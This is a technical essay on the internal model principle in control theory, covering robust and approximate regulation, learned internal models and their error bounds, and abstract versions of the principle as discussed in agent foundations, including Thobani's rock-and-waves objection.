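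A third class has a constant exosystem and a loop that is stable around its operating point. After a small change the loop still settles to a constant, and an integrator can supply any constant. Cruise control on a steady slope is an example. Air resistance grows with the square of the speed, but the integrator still removes the error.

Requiring smoother perturbations, however, probably doesn't help. Bin and colleagues state the theorem for perturbations that are small in value, with no condition on their derivatives. But the functions $q$ in the proof are polynomials with small coefficients, so their derivatives are small too, and the same argument seems to apply. The outcome depends on whether the designer can bound the number of harmonics.

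Several controllers outside the theorem's assumptions achieve zero error in this example. The switch $u = -3\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ works for every $q$ smaller than 1, because the disturbance then stays below 2. A delay line with period $2\pi$ also works in principle, since the required input has that period for every $q$, although the high harmonics fade very slowly. Bin and colleagues leave open whether discontinuous or infinite-dimensional controllers can recover robust exactness in general. They also warn that building either kind may require approximations that bring the error back.

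The theorem gives no lower bound on the error. With a gain of 10, the term $0.01\cos 2t$ causes an error of about 0.001 even if the controller has no oscillator at 2 rad/s, and more gain reduces it further. Bin and colleagues conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for uncertain nonlinear plants. Their conclusion seems right when the designer knows nothing about the form of the uncertainty, but too pessimistic for the narrower classes above.

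### Cancelling chosen harmonics

A weaker goal is to remove certain harmonics from the error and tolerate the rest. Astolfi and colleagues do this for disturbances and references with a known period $T$. For each regulated variable, their internal model has an integrator and $\nu$ oscillators, whose frequencies are the first $\nu$ multiples of $2\pi/T$. The error drives the integrators and oscillators, and a nonlinear stabilizer keeps the closed loop stable.

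This works even for a nonlinear plant, provided the loop settles into a motion with period $T$. If the error contained a component at the frequency of one of the oscillators, that oscillator's amplitude would keep growing and the motion would not be periodic, so the component must be zero. The average error must likewise be zero, because otherwise the integrator would drift. The designer therefore doesn't have to calculate the required input in advance.

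Astolfi and colleagues prove that the loop settles when the disturbances and references are small enough and the real plant, including its first derivatives, is close enough to the model used for the design. This isn't guaranteed for larger signals. A nonlinear loop can respond to a periodic input with a motion of twice the period, or with an irregular one, and the argument then doesn't apply.

They tested the method in simulation on a plant with two state variables, whose equations contain products of the state and the input. The outside signal was a constant plus one sinusoid.

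| Oscillators | State variables in the internal model | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.00099 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.00012 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.000022 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.000013 |

The second oscillator reduces the error tenfold and the third about eightfold, but the fifth doesn't even halve it. The simulation may not have settled completely, because the oscillators make the loop settle very slowly.

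A designer may not be able to keep adding oscillators, because each one may reduce the loop's stability margin, and with it the size of the signals that the loop can handle. Astolfi and colleagues cite a result that this doesn't happen for plants with stable internal dynamics, but say that the general relation is "not completely clear".

The remaining error also contains information about the controller. A controller with three oscillators removes the constant part and the first three harmonics from the error but leaves the fourth. A relay with high gain shrinks all the low harmonics by similar factors and removes none. If the plant is known and the gain is limited, an observer could therefore use the error's spectrum to estimate which oscillators the controller contains, even though the total error is never zero.

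### Model size against gain

How much a larger model helps depends on how fast the harmonics fall off. With smooth signals and plants, each harmonic is often smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, as the first rows of the table suggest. Halving the error then takes a fixed number of extra oscillators. For the triangular reference, the error is only inversely proportional to the number of oscillators. If the rest of the loop does nothing to reduce the error, reaching 1% takes about 20 oscillators and reaching 0.1% takes about 200. For a square wave, adding oscillators shrinks the average error but not the largest error, because no finite sum of sinusoids can jump.

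A higher gain can replace part of the internal model. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = d(t) + u$ and the disturbance $d$ is the triangular wave. The controller has a proportional gain of 10 and a resonator at 1 rad/s that responds weakly to the error, so it hardly affects other frequencies. The largest harmonic left in the error is the third, with amplitude 0.0086. The designer can bring all the remaining harmonics below 0.001 either by raising the gain to a little over 90, or by keeping it at 10 and adding resonators at 3, 5 and 7 rad/s, which adds six state variables.

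Marconi and Praly describe the same two routes in earlier work on nonlinear plants. One approximates the required input by polynomials or power series and generates it with a linear internal model, whose dimension tends to grow without limit as the tolerance goes to zero. The other uses high gain, which has the usual problems with noise and with plants that have unstable internal dynamics. Marconi and Praly propose a controller in which the number of state variables and the gain near zero error stay fixed, and only the accuracy of the function $\gamma$ changes. They prove that the error eventually stays within any given tolerance if the approximation of $\gamma$ is close enough.

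Greater accuracy requires a more detailed description of $\gamma$. In this construction, the designer lays a grid of points over the set of steady states, stores the required input at each point, and computes $\gamma$ from the stored values. A smaller error tolerance needs a finer grid. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points if the steady states form a closed curve, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a three-dimensional region. The model can therefore grow while the number of state variables stays fixed, because most of the model is in a table that never changes while the controller runs.

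### What remains of the principle

Read literally, the exact internal model principle applies only to controllers that stay exact under all the allowed changes. No smooth finite controller does so for the perturbed system of the impossibility theorem, so the principle implies nothing about what such a controller must contain.

The dimension count in the proof relates the size of the model to the variety of signals, but it can't serve as a replacement because it also fails when small errors are allowed. A smooth curve can't fill a square, but a long enough one can pass within any given distance of every point in it. Similarly, a few state variables can approximate a family of signals with many more coefficients, if tiny differences in the state make large differences in the output.

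A count of bits does better. The following estimate is rough and not an established theorem. Suppose the required input has $2N+1$ coefficients, each of which may lie anywhere between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and the controller keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ in every case. At the start of some period, disconnect the error signal. The controller has lost an input no larger than $\varepsilon$, so for one period the coefficients of its output stay within some $\kappa\varepsilon$ of the required ones. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the plant and grows with the controller's gain. Two required inputs that differ by more than $2\kappa\varepsilon$ in some coefficient must therefore have left the controller in different states. Counting these cases shows that the state has to hold at least about

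$$(2N+1)\,\log_2\frac{\delta}{\kappa\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

about the signal. With 11 harmonics and $\delta/\kappa\varepsilon = 100$, this comes to about 153 bits. Twenty state variables with a precision of 8 bits each can hold 160, so the count allows a controller of this size to be accurate enough, although the theorem shows that it can't be exact.

As the tolerance shrinks, the number of bits grows without limit. If the gain is so high that $\kappa\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta$, the bound drops to zero and the controller may be a relay with no memory. So, as in the linear case, a small error implies a model of a certain size only if we also know a limit on the gain.

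The same estimate shows why a finite model is enough for any positive tolerance. In the example, even without feedback, the plant turns a disturbance of amplitude $\delta$ at $n$ rad/s into an error of $\delta/n$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.0001, any single harmonic above 100 rad/s causes an error smaller than the tolerance, so the controller does not need to model it.

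## How errors in a learned model become regulation errors

The finite controllers for nonlinear plants rely on a function $\gamma$ that computes the required input from a record of recent inputs. Nobody has a general method for constructing this function exactly, even in simple problems. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2020) therefore designs a controller that fits $\gamma$ to data while it runs, and proves a bound on the regulation error in terms of the accuracy of the fit.

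### A controller that fits its own model

Let $y$ be the error that the controller should bring to zero. The controller works in four steps.

1. A stable linear filter, $\dot\eta = F\eta + Gu$, records the controller's recent inputs, as in Marconi and Praly's design. The filter's state variables serve as the features from which the model predicts.
2. At the ticks of a clock, an identification algorithm takes the current $\eta$ and $u$ and updates a list of parameters $\theta$, so that a function $\hat\gamma(\theta,\eta)$ predicts $u$ as well as possible. The designer chooses the *model set*, the functions that $\hat\gamma$ can become. It may contain only linear functions, or it may be a neural network.
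3. An observer estimates everything that pushes on $y$ besides the input. It corrects this estimate whenever it mispredicts $y$, with a strength set by a gain $\ell$. The fitted function supplies a forecast of how fast the push is changing.
4. The input cancels the estimated push and adds an ordinary stabilising term.

A stripped-down version shows what the forecast contributes. Take the plant $\dot y = d + u$, where $d$ is a disturbance, and the controller

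$$\dot{\hat y} = \hat d + u + 2\ell(y-\hat y),\qquad \dot{\hat d} = p + \ell^2(y-\hat y),\qquad u = -\hat d - \hat y.$$

Here $\hat y$ and $\hat d$ are the observer's estimates, and $p$ is the model's forecast of $\dot d$. With $d = \sin t$, $\ell = 20$ and no model ($p = 0$), the error has an amplitude of 0.072. The error is proportional to $\dot d - p$, so a perfect forecast reduces it to zero, and a forecast that is off by 10% leaves an amplitude of 0.0072. Reaching 0.0072 without a model requires a gain of about 200.

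### The bound

Suppose the error were already zero. The features and the input would then follow some ideal course, and one choice of parameters, $\theta^\star$, would fit it best. Let $\varepsilon^\star$ be the prediction error that remains with this choice. Bin and colleagues prove that, once $\ell$ exceeds a certain threshold,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}|y(t)| \;\le\; \alpha\,\limsup_{t\to\infty}|\varepsilon^\star(t)|$$

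for some constant $\alpha$. If the model set contains a function that predicts perfectly, $\varepsilon^\star$ is zero and regulation is exact. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for nonlinear plants, because a model set with finitely many parameters won't contain the right function for every small change in the plant.

The theorem assumes stable internal dynamics and a rough estimate of how strongly the input acts on the plant. It guarantees only that $\alpha$ exists, and $\alpha$ may differ between trajectories, so a designer who wants an error below 0.01 can't use the theorem to calculate how accurate the model must be.

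The bound refers to ideal data, which the controller never receives. It has to learn from the inputs it actually applies, and these are wrong as long as the error isn't zero. Bad data could lead to a bad model, which would produce more bad data. A large $\ell$ prevents this. In simplified form, let $E$ be the eventual error and suppose that it corrupts the data by at most $aE$. If a corruption of this size adds at most $caE/\ell$ to the error, then

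$$E \le \alpha\varepsilon^\star + \frac{ca}{\ell}E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^\star}{1-ca/\ell}.$$

When $\ell$ is twice $ca$, learning from corrupted data at most doubles the bound.

By the same theorem, the designer can bring the error below any positive tolerance by raising $\ell$, however wrong the fitted function is. So a good learned model is sufficient for a small error, but the theorem does not show that it is necessary. Theorems that infer a model from performance need different premises. With a good model, the threshold for $\ell$ no longer depends on the tolerance, so the gain can stay moderate and the observer amplifies less noise.

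### Reading the prediction error off the regulation error

In a related design by Bin and Marconi, the connection is an equation. The internal model is a chain of $d$ variables driven by the error,

$$\dot\eta_i = \eta_{i+1} + g^i h_i e \quad (i<d),\qquad \dot\eta_d = \psi(\eta,\theta) + g^d h_d e,$$

where $g$ is a gain, the $h_i$ are fixed coefficients and $\psi$ is the fitted function. Solving the last equation for $e$ gives

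$$e = \frac{\dot\eta_d - \psi(\eta,\theta)}{h_d\,g^d}.$$

The numerator is the model's error in predicting $\dot\eta_d$ from $\eta$, so the regulation error is the prediction error divided by a known number. With $g = 10$, $d = 4$ and $h_d = 1$, a prediction error of 1 produces a regulation error of 0.0001. Even $\psi = 0$, which amounts to having no model of how the signal changes, can therefore give good regulation.

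In this design, we can also use $e$ to bound the prediction error. If $e$ stays below $10^{-6}$ at the same gain, the prediction error stays below 0.01. As with the linear controllers earlier, this requires knowing the gain. It also requires knowing that the controller contains a $\psi$ and where it is, so we can't use the equation to tell whether an unknown controller has such a component.

Bin and Marconi also consider signals outside the class for which the designer chose the model. A version of the controller that caps the output of $\psi$ still achieves practical regulation when they can bound the required signals, but the guarantee then depends only on the gain and no longer on the prediction error.

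### What more data can and can't fix

Prediction errors have several causes, and collecting more data removes only some of them.

If no function in the model set is right, an error remains even with unlimited data. Bin and colleagues show this in a simulation where a Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system) has to follow a triangular wave. The controller is not given the oscillator's coefficient or the wave's frequency. Its model set consists of polynomials in six features, with only odd powers. All the runs use $\ell = 20$, so the differences between them come from the model.

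| Highest power in the model | Parameters to fit | Reduction of the largest error, compared with no model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | more than 15 times |
| 3 | 62 | more than 120 times |
| 5 | 314 | more than 200 times |

The last step multiplies the number of parameters by five but reduces the error by a factor of only about 1.7. It also makes the loop settle more slowly, since each parameter takes time to converge.

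Replacing the fixed list of functions with a *Gaussian process* makes the choice of model set less critical. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that assumes roughly how smooth the unknown function is and predicts its value at a new point mainly from nearby data. Errors that came from a wrong model set then become errors from missing data, which more data can reduce. *Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation via Gaussian Process* (2022) was the first attempt, as far as its authors knew, to combine this method with an internal-model regulator. *Data-driven Output Regulation via Gaussian Processes and Luenberger Internal Models* (Gentilini, Bin and Marconi, 2022) gives bounds on the regulation error under only coarse assumptions about the required input, and reports simulations in which its controller does better than earlier designs. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (Harry, Guay and colleagues,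 2025) presents a version in which the state of the loop converges to a bounded set that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

Even if the model set contains the right function, the learner can't identify it from data that vary too little. If the features stay constant, for example, a thousand samples contain no more information than one. The signals must keep varying enough to determine the parameters, a condition control theorists call *persistence of excitation*.

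Designers often make the fit well defined by adding a penalty on large parameters, called *regularisation*. This introduces a bias. Suppose there is a single feature with a true coefficient $\theta$. Least squares with a penalty $\omega\theta^2$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{S}{S+\omega}\,\theta,$$

where $S$ is the weighted sum of the squared feature values. In the simulation above, each sample counts 1% less than the one after it, so the weights add up to 100, and $\omega$ is 0.001. If the feature is a sinusoid of amplitude 1, then $S$ is about 50 and the estimate is 0.002% too low. If the amplitude is 0.01, then $S$ is about 0.005 and the estimate is 17% too low. Bin and colleagues note that regularisation generally prevents exact regulation even when the model set contains the right function, although a smaller penalty makes the bias as small as desired.

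Averaging over samples reduces noise in the recorded inputs, but forgetting old samples limits the reduction. If each sample has 1% less weight than the next, averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of 14 at most, however long the controller runs. Slower forgetting averages over more samples, but the model then takes longer to follow changes in the plant. Noise in the features doesn't average out even without forgetting. In ordinary least squares with one feature, noise with a tenth of the feature's variance makes the estimated coefficient 9% too low, and more data doesn't remove this error.

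The identifier can be much simpler if the designer knows that the plant and exosystem are linear, because the model then needs only the coefficients of a linear equation. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (2025) uses such an identifier online to update the internal model's matrix.

### Too few or too many components

A controller can also cope with unknown frequencies without fitting any parameters. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012), in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation*, do this with an equation that every signal in a family satisfies. A sinusoid $u$ of frequency $\omega$ satisfies $\ddot u = -\omega^2 u$, but this equation contains the unknown $\omega$. If $u_k$ stands for the $k$-th derivative of $u$, and $u_0$ for $u$ itself, we can eliminate $\omega$:

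$$u_4 = \frac{u_2^3 - 2u_1u_2u_3 + u_0u_3^2}{u_0u_2 - u_1^2}.$$

Sinusoids of every frequency satisfy this equation. A component with four state variables that obeys it can therefore generate any sinusoid, and the component's state determines the frequency. For a sum of $m$ sinusoids, the method of Isidori and colleagues requires $4m$ state variables.

Suppose the required input actually contains $m_0$ sinusoids. If $m$ is at least $m_0$, the error goes to zero, and under a slightly stronger stability condition on the plant it does so exponentially. If $m$ is smaller, the equation is wrong by some amount $\nu$, and

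$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}|e(t)| \le \frac{c}{g^{4m+1}}\,\max|\nu|,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $g$ is again a gain. The theorem has a technical condition, which holds for $m < m_0$ if the sinusoids left out of the model are weak enough.

They tested a controller with $m = 2$ and $g = 10$ in simulation on a modified Van der Pol oscillator. At first the reference was a sum of two sinusoids, and because the plant is nonlinear, the required input had eight components. With a model for only two of them, the error was still of the order of $10^{-4}$. After 25 seconds they removed one sinusoid from the reference, which left two components in the required input, and the error went to zero. Later they lowered the reference's frequency from 1 to 0.5 rad/s over ten seconds. The error stayed bounded during the change and vanished afterwards. Finally they set the reference to zero, which left the model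 with more components than necessary, and the error still went to zero.

The error of $10^{-4}$ alone is not enough to infer that the model covered a quarter of the components. In the bound, $g^{4m+1}$ is $10^9$, which can compensate for a very poor model. The drawback is a coefficient proportional to $g^8$, or $10^8$, between the error signal and the internal model. Isidori and colleagues acknowledge that such high powers of the gain may cause problems in practice when $m$ is large.

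If a learned model has more components than it needs, even zero regulation error doesn't show that every learned parameter corresponds to something in the exosystem. For example, a controller might tune the frequencies of two oscillators when the required input contains only one sinusoid. One oscillator has to converge to the sinusoid's frequency, but the other can settle at any frequency as long as its amplitude goes to zero.

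### Learning without an adaptation law

Wang, Guay and Braatz (2026), in *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation*, present a related design, which assumes that the required input satisfies a linear differential equation of order $n$ with unknown coefficients. A filter with $2n$ state variables processes a signal derived from the controller's input. In the zero-error steady state, the filter's state variables satisfy $n$ linear equations in the $n$ unknown coefficients. The controller solves a smoothed version of these equations at every moment and uses the solution to compute the required input. The design is "nonadaptive" because no separate rule adjusts the coefficients step by step.

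The theorem guarantees exact regulation from any initial state, under strong assumptions:

- The references and disturbances consist of constants and finitely many sinusoids.
- The required input is a polynomial in the exosystem's state, so it also contains only finitely many sinusoids.
- The plant has stable internal dynamics, in a sense that also limits their response to errors.
- Every sinusoid for which the model has room is actually present.

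The polynomial assumption limits the number of harmonics, which is why regulation can remain exact here when the plant changes. The last assumption excludes the spare components that Isidori and colleagues allow. The theorem also excludes the triangular wave and gives no bound on the error for signals that satisfy the assumptions only approximately.

Wang and colleagues simulate a Duffing system with an unknown disturbance frequency of 0.5 rad/s. The required input contains this frequency and three times this frequency, so the coefficients the controller has to find are 0.5625, 0, 2.5 and 0. The estimates converge to these values, and the error is close to zero within 50 seconds. One feedback gain in this simulation adapts, starting at zero and growing while there is an error. The controller ends up with a correct model of the signal in this case because the assumptions and the design ensure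 it, which a small error alone would not.

### Right on the path, wrong elsewhere

All these bounds use the model's prediction error along the trajectory that the loop settles into, so errors elsewhere in the model do not affect them.

Take two features that in steady state equal $\eta_1 = A\cos t$ and $\eta_2 = A\sin t$, and let the required input be simply $\eta_1$. The model set contains all polynomials with odd powers up to three, so it includes the right function. But as long as the amplitude $A$ is 1, the features stay on a circle where $\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2 = 1$, and the functions $\eta_1$ and $\eta_1(\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2)$ have the same values. The data can't separate them. Least squares with a very small penalty on the squared parameters settles on the mixture

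$$\hat\gamma = \tfrac23\,\eta_1 + \tfrac13\,\eta_1(\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2).$$

The model's prediction error is practically zero at amplitude 1. But if the amplitude rises to 2, the model predicts an input of amplitude 4, twice the required amplitude. Data from both amplitudes would identify the right function. But if the amplitude stays at 2 until the controller has forgotten the earlier data, the fitted model becomes $\tfrac19\eta_1 + \tfrac29\eta_1(\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2)$. When the amplitude returns to 1, this model predicts only a third of the required input.

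A model that predicts well may not stay accurate for long without feedback. If its frequency is 1% too high, its forecasts of the next moment are nearly right, and feedback keeps correcting its phase. Without the error signal, its phase drifts until, after 50 periods, the model's output pushes in exactly the wrong direction.

High gain can hide both defects. After the amplitude changes, the observer in Bin, Bernard and Marconi's design keeps correcting its estimate of the push while the identifier fits a new function. If $\ell$ is large, the regulation error may hardly rise in the meantime, even though the model is wrong by a factor of two.

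## The abstract principle when the error never reaches zero

The bounds so far concern controllers whose equations we know at least in outline. Trained AI systems don't have such equations, so people in agent foundations mostly discuss an abstract version of the internal model principle that uses only sets and functions. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proved it for abstract automata, systems that move between states in discrete steps. This version doesn't require linearity or a notion of distance. Without distance, it can't distinguish small errors from large ones, so it classes each state only as good or not good.

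### Conditions and conclusion

Let $X$ be the set of joint states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller. A function $\alpha$ takes each joint state to the next one, and a function $\gamma$ picks out the controller's part of a joint state. $K$ is the set of good states, which in the standard case are exactly those with zero error. As Wonham stated the principle in 2018, it has four conditions:

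- *Internal stability.* From any start, the system reaches a set $X^*$ after finitely many steps and stays there. $X^*$ contains exactly one joint state for each state of the exosystem.
- *Perfect regulation.* Every state in $X^*$ is good.
- *Error feedback.* While the joint state is in $K$, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. In other words, the controller is *autonomous* there.
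- *Detectability.* Two different states in $X^*$ never lead to the same sequence of controller states.

It follows that the controller has its own update rule $\alpha_C$, with

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K,$$

and that $\gamma$ is injective on $X^*$, which means that different joint states always come with different controller states. An observer who knows the matching can therefore follow the exosystem by watching only the controller.

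In the proof, autonomy gives the update rule directly. Now suppose that two different states in $X^*$ had the same controller state. The controller would then go through the same sequence of states from both, since its next state depends only on its current one, but detectability rules this out.

For example, suppose the exosystem is a signal $s$ that alternates between 0 and 1, and the controller's state $w$ should always equal $s$. The controller flips $w$ when there is no error and leaves $w$ unchanged when there is an error.

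| Signal and controller now | Error | Signal and controller next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 0 |

After at most one step, the system alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1). In those states the controller flips by itself, as the signal does, so its update rule is a copy of the exosystem's.

Detectability plays the same role here as the proviso that the leak-free tank made necessary in the linear case. The tank's proportional controller has no state, so it can't distinguish one water level from another. Wonham notes that we can drop the detectability condition by merging all exosystem states that the controller can't distinguish. For a controller without a state, this leaves a single exosystem state, and a copy of it contains no information. The switching controller $u = 3\,\operatorname{sign}(e)$, which reached zero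 error without a model, therefore satisfies the abstract principle only trivially.

Error feedback is an assumption here, but Wonham also derives it from structural stability. He starts with a controller whose next state may depend on the exosystem and the plant as well as on its own present state. He then assumes that small changes can move the exosystem and plant through all their possible states without altering the controller's trajectory or disturbing regulation. The controller's next state therefore can't depend on either. If small errors are allowed, the controller's trajectory could vary slightly from one plant to another, so the same argument would show only that the dependence is weak.

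### When the error persists

Suppose the error becomes small but never reaches zero. If $K$ contains only the states with zero error, the system doesn't stay in $K$, and perfect regulation fails. If we enlarge $K$ to include every state within the tolerance, the system stays in $K$, but the controller still receives and responds to an error signal there. Baltieri and colleagues give this as an example of a control strategy that violates the autonomy condition. When there is noise and the target set has a margin, the controller has to react to the noise to keep the system inside the margin.

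The theorem doesn't apply to the following relay, whose error never reaches zero. Suppose a target moves round a twelve-position dial, one position per step, and a pointer follows it with a tolerance of one position. At each step the controller moves the pointer to where the target has just been, so the pointer is always one position behind. When the pointer is at 12, the target could be at 11, 12 or 1 within the tolerance, and the pointer would move to whichever position the target was in. The theorem requires the controller to be autonomous in $K$, but this one isn't, because the pointer's position doesn't determine its next position.

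We could shrink $K$ to the twelve combinations that occur in the long run. In those, the pointer always advances by one, so its next position depends only on its present one. All the conditions now hold, and under the theorem the controller counts as containing a perfect copy of the target's motion, even though it only repeats what it receives. If someone stops the target, the pointer catches up and stops too. So depending on how we choose $K$, the abstract principle either doesn't apply to the relay or applies but reveals nothing about how the relay works inside. Baltieri and colleagues avoid the second outcome with a stricter condition, which the relay fails: the controller's update must be the same for every input that occurs in the long run.

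### Rounding small errors to zero

People working on agent foundations have suggested repairing the principle by coarse-graining the system, so that small errors count as zero and near-autonomy counts as autonomy. They doubted that this would work for chaotic systems, where the discarded errors might compound. Wonham lists metric refinements among the possible extensions of his theorem and expects essentially the same argument to carry over.

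To test this, we need distances. Let the controller follow $w_{t+1} = f(w_t, e_t)$, and suppose that the error changes the controller's next state by at most $\varepsilon$ compared with no error. Suppose also that one step without error stretches the distance between two controller states by at most a factor $L$. Now compare the real controller with an idealised one that starts in the same state and never receives an error. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, so after $T$ steps the gap is at most

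$$D_T = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives:

| $L$ | Largest gap after 10 steps | Largest gap after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | about 1,380 |
| 2 | 10.2 | more than $10^{28}$ |

The doubt about chaotic systems is justified. A standard example of chaos is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Under this rule, a constant push of 0.01 makes the gap grow to 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.31 in the first five steps, exactly as the bound allows. Soon afterwards, the idealised controller no longer usefully describes the real one.

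In the row for $L = 0.9$, the gap never exceeds 0.1, but the controller still can't be a copy of an exosystem that keeps moving. It shrinks all distances between states, so without input it settles to the same fixed state wherever it starts. For example, a memory that loses 10% of its contents per step and receives 0.01 per step from the error holds a steady 0.1. The idealised version empties, because rounding the error to zero removes the input that sustains the memory. The gap between the two is within the bound, but it is the entire signal.

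Integrators and undamped oscillators have $L = 1$, and for them rounding works only for a limited time. If the signal has a size of about 1, the idealised controller is accurate to within 10% for ten steps. If the pushes are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical gap reaches about 0.1 only after a hundred steps.

A digital memory is an exception, because it stretches some distances and shrinks others. Suppose the two-state controller stores $w$ as a voltage near 0 or near 1, and its circuit pulls the voltage back to the nearer value at every step. A disturbance of 0.01 disappears before the next one arrives. Rounding is then harmless for as long as the controller runs, even though its two states never merge.

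The same reasoning gives an approximate version of the injective map, although this is a simple estimate and not an established theorem. Suppose two states of the exosystem lead, after $T$ steps, to controller states at least $\delta$ apart. Both courses may have drifted by up to $D_T$, so the controller states at the start must have been at least

$$\frac{\delta - 2D_T}{L^T}$$

apart. With $\delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $T = 10$, this comes to 0.8, so the controller's present state clearly distinguishes the two. With $L = 2$ it is only 0.012 for $T = 5$, and for $T = 6$ it is negative and guarantees nothing.

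In these formulas, $\varepsilon$ is the error's effect on the controller, not the error itself. If the controller amplifies a regulation error of 0.0001 a hundredfold, the effect is 0.01. So the abstract version also needs a limit on gain before a small error implies anything. According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), an exact internal model seems unrealistic in complex, variable environments such as those nervous systems face, so designers there have to trade feedback gain against calibration.

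### A controller that ignores small errors

The original theorem can apply with a tolerance above zero, without any rounding. Its proof relies on the controller receiving no input while the state is good, which is also true of a controller that ignores every error within the tolerance.

Someone who resets a watch only when it is a full minute off uses it in this way. Between resets, the watch receives no information about the correct time. To stay within a minute of the correct time forever without a reset, it would have to run at exactly the right average rate. A real watch that gains a second a day needs a reset every 60 days, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the time between resets still shows how accurate the watch is. If it goes from exactly right to a minute off in 60 days, its average rate is wrong by a second a day, whatever its mechanism.

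If an approximate controller rarely needs correction, that can be better evidence of a model than a small error is. The relay on the dial also stays within its tolerance, but it needs a new reading at every step.

### The rock and the waves

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani questions whether the internal model in the theorem's conclusion is worth having, even without a tolerance. He argues that the definition covers systems that plainly contain no model, such as a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length matches the height of the ground under the wheel. Like the relay, the spring only responds to what happens to it. One could exclude it by requiring that the world has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect.

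That requirement does not rule out Thobani's other example. Waves hit a beach at regular intervals, alternating between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave affects the rock. The rock is radioactive and its emissions follow a reliable pattern, so its physical state shows how much time has passed.

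The rock's location and age together determine the height of the current wave. If the rock is on the beach, the waves are high at even times, and if it is on the seabed, they are high at odd times. We can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for high waves and one for low, and the rock alternates between them just as the waves do. This means the rock contains an internal model of the waves by the principle's definition. The same construction works for any exosystem with a definite update rule, as long as the "controller" contains a clock and a lasting trace of how the exosystem started.

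Thobani gives two reasons why the rock is not a model. First, nothing uses the match between rock and waves to achieve anything. Second, the groups are defined by the waves, so identifying the rock's group without looking at the waves would require a feature that the group's states share, or an infinitely long list of those states. He proposes that a genuine model must contain variables that an agent uses to predict variables in the target system.

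The objection is strong against the abstract principle but weaker against the linear one. In the linear proof, the controller's state must produce the input that keeps the error at zero. Removing the integrator from a cruise control makes the car slow down on the hill, whereas removing the rock doesn't change the waves. The abstract version combines everything that happens into one function, $\alpha$, and none of its conditions requires the controller to affect the plant.

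Allowing a tolerance makes the problem worse. An exact match requires the rock's clock to stay accurate forever, which is impossible for any real rock. If the match only has to last a few days and can include an occasional mistake, ordinary rocks may qualify.

### As a selection theorem

People in agent foundations who hoped to use the abstract principle as a selection theorem have found it not very helpful in its present form, partly because of the rock example and several other features of the principle.

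The theorem's kind of model is only a correlation. Two accurate clocks in different towns match perfectly, but if someone smashes one, the other keeps running. People usually expect an agent's world model, by contrast, to change when the world does. The theorem also covers only the good states, but an agent that steers the world out of a bad state presumably needs to know something about bad states. Because the theorem sorts states only into good and not good, it can't be used to show that one controller does better than another.

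Finally, the theorem covers only deterministic systems. A controller that receives no input can't keep matching a world with random events, so it has to keep taking readings, which means it isn't autonomous. To allow for either random events or persistent small errors, the theorem therefore has to drop autonomy and let the controller respond to the world while it succeeds.

Ruffini's approach does this and also excludes the rock. He compares the record of the world's behaviour with the regulator on and off, and measures how much shorter the record's shortest description is with the regulator on. If there is a reduction, explanations in which the world and the regulator share little information become less probable, exponentially so as the reduction grows. A rock that affects nothing produces no reduction. The result doesn't require zero error, linearity or smoothness. However, shared information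 is a much weaker conclusion than a matching update rule, and it is only probable.

### Controller states as beliefs

Baltieri and colleagues keep Wonham's setting but change what the controller models. They think it is hard to justify requiring each exosystem state to go with exactly one joint state. This condition fails, for instance, if the plant contains a pendulum that swings harmlessly and can be at any point of its swing. Without the condition, they still prove that the autonomous controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. Many joint states may correspond to one controller state, so the model is a simplified version of the system.

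Baltieri and colleagues then interpret each controller state as the belief that the true joint state is one of those compatible with it. Suppose a controller alternates between states A and B while a target moves round the twelve-position dial, and state A always coincides with an even position. An observer can interpret state A as the belief that the position is even. After the next step, the controller is in state B, which stands for the correct belief that the position is odd. They prove that every model in the control-theoretic sense can be read this way, as a simple form of Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner updates beliefs about something that changes. These beliefs only distinguish what is possible from what is not, without assigning probabilities.

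It is an odd kind of Bayesian reasoning, because observations never change the beliefs: the controller is autonomous, so it receives no input. This interpretation doesn't answer Thobani's objection either, because an observer could interpret the rock's states as beliefs about the waves in the same way. But it makes clear that such a model is a relation that an outside observer describes, and not necessarily a mechanism inside the system.

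The target set in this version may include a margin, but the system must eventually stay inside the set, and the controller must then be autonomous, meaning that it runs without using its observations. Like Wonham's theorem, this one therefore does not apply when there is noise. The more general idea of Bayesian filtering still applies, because a filter normally uses its observations. A controller that constantly corrects small errors looks more like an ordinary filter than an autonomous copy does.

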